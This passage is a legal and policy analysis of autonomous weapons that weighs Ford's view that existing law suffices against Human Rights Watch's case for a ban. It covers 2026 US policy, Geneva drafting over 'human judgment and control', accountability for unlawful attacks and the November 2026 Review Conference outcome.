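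The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants new rules on autonomous weapons, also accepts part of Ford's view. It told the same session that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control the weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". That requirement allows programmed control, but is hard to meet when the commander can't foresee those circumstances.

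A human decision at the moment of attack doesn't guarantee understanding either. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that recommended people as targets during the Gaza war. Operators often spent about twenty seconds on each recommendation, and the reported error rate was 10 percent. At that pace, one operator could approve 180 people in an hour, including about 18 wrongly chosen if the checks caught none of the errors. Lavender left the final decision to people, so it wasn't an autonomous weapon. But Roff and Moyes's second premise describes this situation, and a rule that only required a person to approve every strike would not prevent it.

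Ford's account answers the objection less well where civilians come and go. "Reasonable certainty" doesn't specify how old a commander's information may be, or how large an area she can judge at once. His test also concerns whether the weapon will behave lawfully, but part of the objection would remain even if it did. Someone who thinks a person must consider each killing won't accept a low error rate as a substitute. Ford can reply that the law of armed conflict has never required this of artillery crews, who often can't see whom they hit. That is fair about the crews, but somebody has usually chosen the target they are firing at.

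### American policy in 2026

The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, first issued in 2012. The latest published revision, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply such levels of judgment when the weapons use force. This rule doesn't require anyone to approve a particular strike. But a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The War on the Rocks article is closer to the directive's wording. It says that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and that talk of a "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight.

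On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision reduced human judgment or shortened testing. The order makes Ford's question about law and policy important. If appropriate human judgment is only policy, a president can have it rewritten in three months, but any control the law requires would still apply after the revision.

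Congress could make the phrase more permanent. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the bill did not specify what that judgment would involve.

The United States has moved further from the term "human control" in Geneva. At the March 2026 session its delegates rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to Mako and Al-Thani. The United States holds that existing law doesn't require a fixed standard of control. Ford agrees that existing law is mostly sufficient, but his reason is that it requires weapons to be under their users' control, so he would have trouble defending his government's refusal to use the term.

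### The wording of the Geneva draft

The draft that states took into the 2026 talks, the Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Such judgment and control, it stated, "is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. It then listed measures that states should take:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
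- limit the types of target, duration, geographical area and number of engagements;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

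Much of this resembles Ford's analysis, since the limits on duration and perimeter correspond to his control through time and space. The limit on engagements is a useful addition because a weapon that may strike only once can make only one mistake before someone has to check the results. The fourth measure is weaker than it seems, since a weapon with a self-destruct timer and no radio link could satisfy it.

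An earlier draft, from November 2024, went further and would have prohibited the use of systems that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft did not include this prohibition, and in January Human Rights Watch asked states to add one. Human Rights Watch also objected to the removal of a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for its use. Similar wording had returned by August, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) noted in a working paper, but delegates then argued over whether to qualify it again.

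The chair also moved the control language from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. This is the chair's own explanation, as reported in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move suggests that the control requirement adds something to existing law, which Ford denies. But it was a drafting choice, and states had not agreed that existing law lacked such a duty.

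At the final session the dispute was over word order. The chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer clearly described the control. Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could be read as requiring ongoing human control. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army uses, and that the essential thing is human judgment in applying the law. Canada and Panama preferred the original wording but were willing to compromise. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the session, Bonnie Docherty asked states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

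Delegates also disagreed about the measures. The Red Cross wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the chair's latest suggestions had dropped. It also wanted to restore an older rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which would allow attacks on tanks but not on a school that officers had turned into a headquarters. The Red Cross regarded all the measures as required, while Canada said they were not obligations that all had to be met together. Even the Red Cross noted that the measures set no maximum area or duration, so the 90-day patrol would not have broken them by its length alone.

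The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair's summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, described a requirement of control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said hours before the adoption that it understood the phrase to set no standard beyond existing law and not to require constant, direct control. Russia later called human control important but said states should choose its form. A government that holds either view can accept the phrase without changing any of its weapons.

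## Whether a ban or a new treaty is needed

Ford argues against judging autonomous weapons as a class, starting from the view that autonomy is a capability engineers can build from many technologies. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts for people in a town both select and engage targets, but they have little else in common that is legally relevant. Ford concludes that such weapons are not "a homogeneous category" that either complies with the law or doesn't.

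Variety alone doesn't prove this, because very different things can share a defect that justifies banning them all. Poisons vary widely, and the law forbids armies to use any of them. Ford therefore also needs his claim that autonomy alone neither makes a weapon indiscriminate nor causes unnecessary suffering. That claim is plausible, because a bullet makes the same wound whether a person or a computer aimed it, and people can aim at least some autonomous weapons at military targets. If autonomy gives these weapons no common defect, lawyers have to examine each system and its intended use.

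This works as an account of present law, but a ban would change the law, and Ford's article contains no sustained argument against a treaty. He cites a 2013 paper in which Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued that a ban would not work, but only as an example of the view that existing rules are adequate. Concluding that a ban would be unwise because existing law is sufficient requires a further premise, for example that a ban would keep more accurate weapons out of use or that only careful armies would obey it. Legal analysis can't establish such premises because they are predictions about armies.

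Law that is sufficient for judges can also be too vague for engineers to use when designing a weapon. A treaty could set a numerical threshold for reasonable certainty, or limit how old a commander's information may be, without contradicting Ford.

### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called on states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. It defined these as weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks. Ford disputes its first legal argument, that machines lack the judgment to obey the rules on distinction and proportionality.

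Ford usually answers that commanders can restrict a weapon to places where its use will comply with the rules. Human Rights Watch replied that one can almost always describe a lawful use for a widely condemned weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, used to point out that an army could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert. Armies then used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. In 2008 more than a hundred states adopted a treaty banning them.

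This reply is effective because it accepts Ford's legal premise. A weapon can be lawful in some uses and still be worth banning if armies that own it won't keep to those uses. The drone strike at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station is some evidence that they won't. But the comparison with cluster munitions has a weakness, because nearly all of them share the same physical faults, whereas autonomous weapons vary. Engineers can also build in some restrictions, such as software that stops the weapon from firing outside a set area.

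### Criminal responsibility for an unlawful attack

Human Rights Watch also argued that nobody could be held responsible for much of the harm these weapons would do. A machine can't be guilty, since a crime requires a mental state as well as an act. Punishment would also mean nothing to a machine, so prosecutors would have to charge a person.

Ford gives the example of a weapon that someone activates in January and that hits an airliner in April. A prosecutor charging that person would have to prove causation and intent, which the three-month gap makes difficult.

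To find causation, courts look for a closer connection than the fact that the airliner would have landed safely if nobody had activated the weapon, since it would also have landed safely if nobody had built the weapon. Between January and April, the weapon chose its own target, technicians may have changed its software, and the airline may have changed its route. The defence would blame one of these events. That argument is weaker if the event was foreseeable, and a commander who leaves a weapon running for months should expect airlines to change their routes.

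Intent is harder to prove. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians. It generally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The commander probably was not thinking of any airliner in January.

What she knew about the weapon could change this. Suppose that 20 airliners a day cross the area, and that in tests the weapon mistook one airliner in 1,000 for a bomber. Over 90 days it would encounter 1,800 airliners, and the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 83 percent. A commander who had seen those figures would have known that a crash was likely, but it is doubtful that this amounts to knowing that one *would* happen. Most lawyers think that recklessness, which means knowingly running an unjustified risk, is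 not enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases about attacks on civilians, so the verdict might depend on the court.

The commander's duties also continue after January. If she learns in March that airliners have begun crossing the area and leaves the weapon running, a prosecutor can focus on that decision, which she made knowing the danger.

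Ford also considers whether several people could be liable together as co-perpetrators. Co-perpetration normally requires a common plan, and a programmer who finished her work years earlier shares no criminal plan with a commander she has never met.

### Command responsibility

Superiors can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The superior must have had effective control, meaning the practical ability to stop the subordinate. Ford recognises that this doctrine may fail when a system might not obey. If a commander orders a weapon to stop and it carries on, the commander did not have effective control over it.

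This result is perverse, because the commander of the weapon least likely to follow orders would have the best defence. A prosecutor could avoid this result by focusing on the decision to use the weapon. A commander who knew that the weapon might not follow orders and still deployed it among civilians may be directly responsible for that choice.

Test results can be evidence of what a commander knew. If the weapons review found that the system confused airliners with bombers in cloud, and she received the report, she can't plead ignorance. This creates a bad incentive, because commanders know less if their army tests less. The "should have known" standard limits how much that protects them.

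Human Rights Watch objected that command responsibility covers crimes, and that a machine without a mental state doesn't commit any. It added that a commander may lack the technical knowledge to foresee an unlawful act, or the time or the radio link to stop it. The first point seems right, and it counts against treating the weapon as a soldier. The doctrine still applies between people, so a colonel who learns that a captain is deliberately launching these weapons at civilians, and does nothing, is liable under it.

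### State responsibility and what remains of the gap

A state can be responsible without any individual being guilty. Under the 1977 protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. Ford relies on state responsibility to cover acts nobody foresaw. The government whose forces activated the weapon in January would be responsible for the airliner in April, even if every officer involved had behaved well.

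But the state owes compensation only if the attack broke the law. The legality of an attack depends on what the people responsible could reasonably have known, so an army that took every feasible precaution and still hit an airliner may not have broken the law. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser equipped with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to victims' families without admitting liability. People decided to fire in that case, so the difficulty existed before autonomous weapons.

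Victims would find it hard to sue anyone. Human Rights Watch pointed out that the US government is presumptively immune from civil suits, and that its contractors are immune when they build a weapon to government specifications and don't deliberately mislead the military. A no-fault scheme could compensate victims without proof of a defect, but it wouldn't establish who was to blame.

Human Rights Watch overstated the obstacles to accountability when it called them "insurmountable". Existing law covers anyone who uses an autonomous weapon in order to kill civilians. It also covers some recklessness, and national military law can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime, as American law does with negligent dereliction of duty. This leaves harm that nobody intended or foresaw and that no provable carelessness caused.

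Ordinary missiles also cause harm of this kind, but autonomous weapons would probably cause more of it, because they take over choices for which a court could have tried a soldier. A soldier who knowingly shoots a man raising his hands to surrender has committed a crime. If a machine shoots him because it fails to recognise the gesture, investigators have to look for fault among the people who chose its training pictures, tested it, approved it and launched it, and each may have done a reasonable job. The victim's family can get some money under state responsibility if the government admits a violation or chooses to pay, but that doesn't deter an individual officer the way the threat of prison does.

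### The moral objections

Human Rights Watch also argued from human dignity. It said a machine can't understand the value of a life or what it means to end one, so letting it decide who dies fails to treat the victim as a person. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made a similar objection in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). She called such decisions by algorithm a "moral red line" and said better technology could not fix the problem.

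If she is right, Ford's method cannot answer the objection, because test results and restrictions concern how often the weapon kills the wrong person. Ford answers the legal objections at length but does not take up the moral ones, which is consistent with his presenting the article as a discussion of "the relevant issues in international law". A reader could therefore accept his whole legal analysis and still support a ban on moral grounds.

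The dignity argument is hardest to defend when a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill a civilian in 5 of every 100 attacks and a machine does so in 3. Over 1,000 attacks, using soldiers instead of the machine would kill 20 more civilians. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter will choose the machine, while someone who thinks that a person must make each decision to kill has to accept the 20 extra deaths or doubt the figures. In 2026 there is good reason to doubt any such figures because armies publish little that would support them, but better evidence might remove that doubt.

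Human Rights Watch connected these moral concerns to the law through the Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference. Under the 1977 protocol's version, established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch argued that no treaty specifically addresses autonomous weapons, so lawyers must consider humanity and public conscience when judging these weapons.

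The critics it was answering called the clause a failsafe for gaps in the law, and said that such gaps are rare. Whether there is a gap depends on what counts as covering a case. Ford holds that the targeting rules already cover these weapons, as they cover every other weapon. On that view the clause adds little, and his article has no section on it. Even if there is a gap, the clause is a weak basis for saying that a weapon is already illegal, and works better as a reason for states to write a new rule. The International Court of Justice cited it in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but found no comprehensive ban on them.

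### From a general ban to a mix of rules

The proposal has changed since Ford wrote. At the September 2026 session, Human Rights Watch welcomed a draft that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate how armies use others. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC asked states to start negotiating a new protocol to the CCW.

A mixed treaty avoids much of Ford's criticism, because its drafters would not have to treat all these weapons alike. They could restrict a ship's missile-defence gun to certain targets and places, and ban a weapon whose effects nobody can predict. The change brings the campaigners closer to Ford's view that the differences between systems matter. But they still want states to write the dividing lines into a treaty, while Ford would leave them to each country's lawyers and commanders.

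Human Rights Watch also wanted the prohibitions to cover autonomous weapons that target people, though it said this could wait for negotiations. Such a ban would be new law, since soldiers are normally lawful targets. It would remove many of the hardest problems of distinction, such as judging whether a person digging beside a road is a lawful target, and would partly meet the dignity objection. Some problems would remain, because a weapon allowed to attack vehicles will also kill whoever is inside and can still mistake a civilian lorry for a military one.

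### The September 2026 report

The Group of Governmental Experts discussed these questions for years before it had a mandate to draft anything like a treaty. In 2023 the parties to the CCW told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations document (2025). The final phrase left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

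The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined the call. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign that Wareham once coordinated, counted 66 parties to the CCW among them.

On the last day of the September session, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that it was uncertain whether states would agree, but they adopted the report by consensus that day. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that the report's elements included a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons, prohibitions and regulations related to existing law, and measures on responsibility and accountability.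 The group recommended that November's Review Conference endorse these elements and decide on future work.

The states had reached consensus on the elements but disagreed about what they were for. Despite its complaint about late changes, Austria wanted to use the elements as the basis for negotiating a protocol. It argued that another mandate only to deliberate would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Britain asked for a mandate that could win broad support, and China asked for one that everybody could accept.

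### The November Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states in favour of a binding instrument at 98 midway through the week. Fourteen states had backed a ban in 2016, but supporting a ban is not the same as supporting a binding instrument.

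NPR reported that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and that the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the talks continued informally to get around Russia's veto. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

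*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, so he is partisan, but his account of the outcome matches the news reports. The majority began the week with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still provided for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected that phrase and the word "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

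The conference therefore agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the expert group will report back in 2028. The decision doesn't require the instrument to be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be seen as falling short. The ICRC regretted the result and renewed its appeal for a binding treaty.

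During the week delegates had also argued over a sentence that would have the new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Ford's thesis is compatible with such an instrument. A government that thinks the current rules are sufficient loses little by writing down how they apply, and gains some assurance that its enemies read them the same way. Ford's article therefore doesn't justify Russia's refusal to negotiate or the American preference for optional guidelines.

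Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions that way, in talks where no single government had a veto. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.
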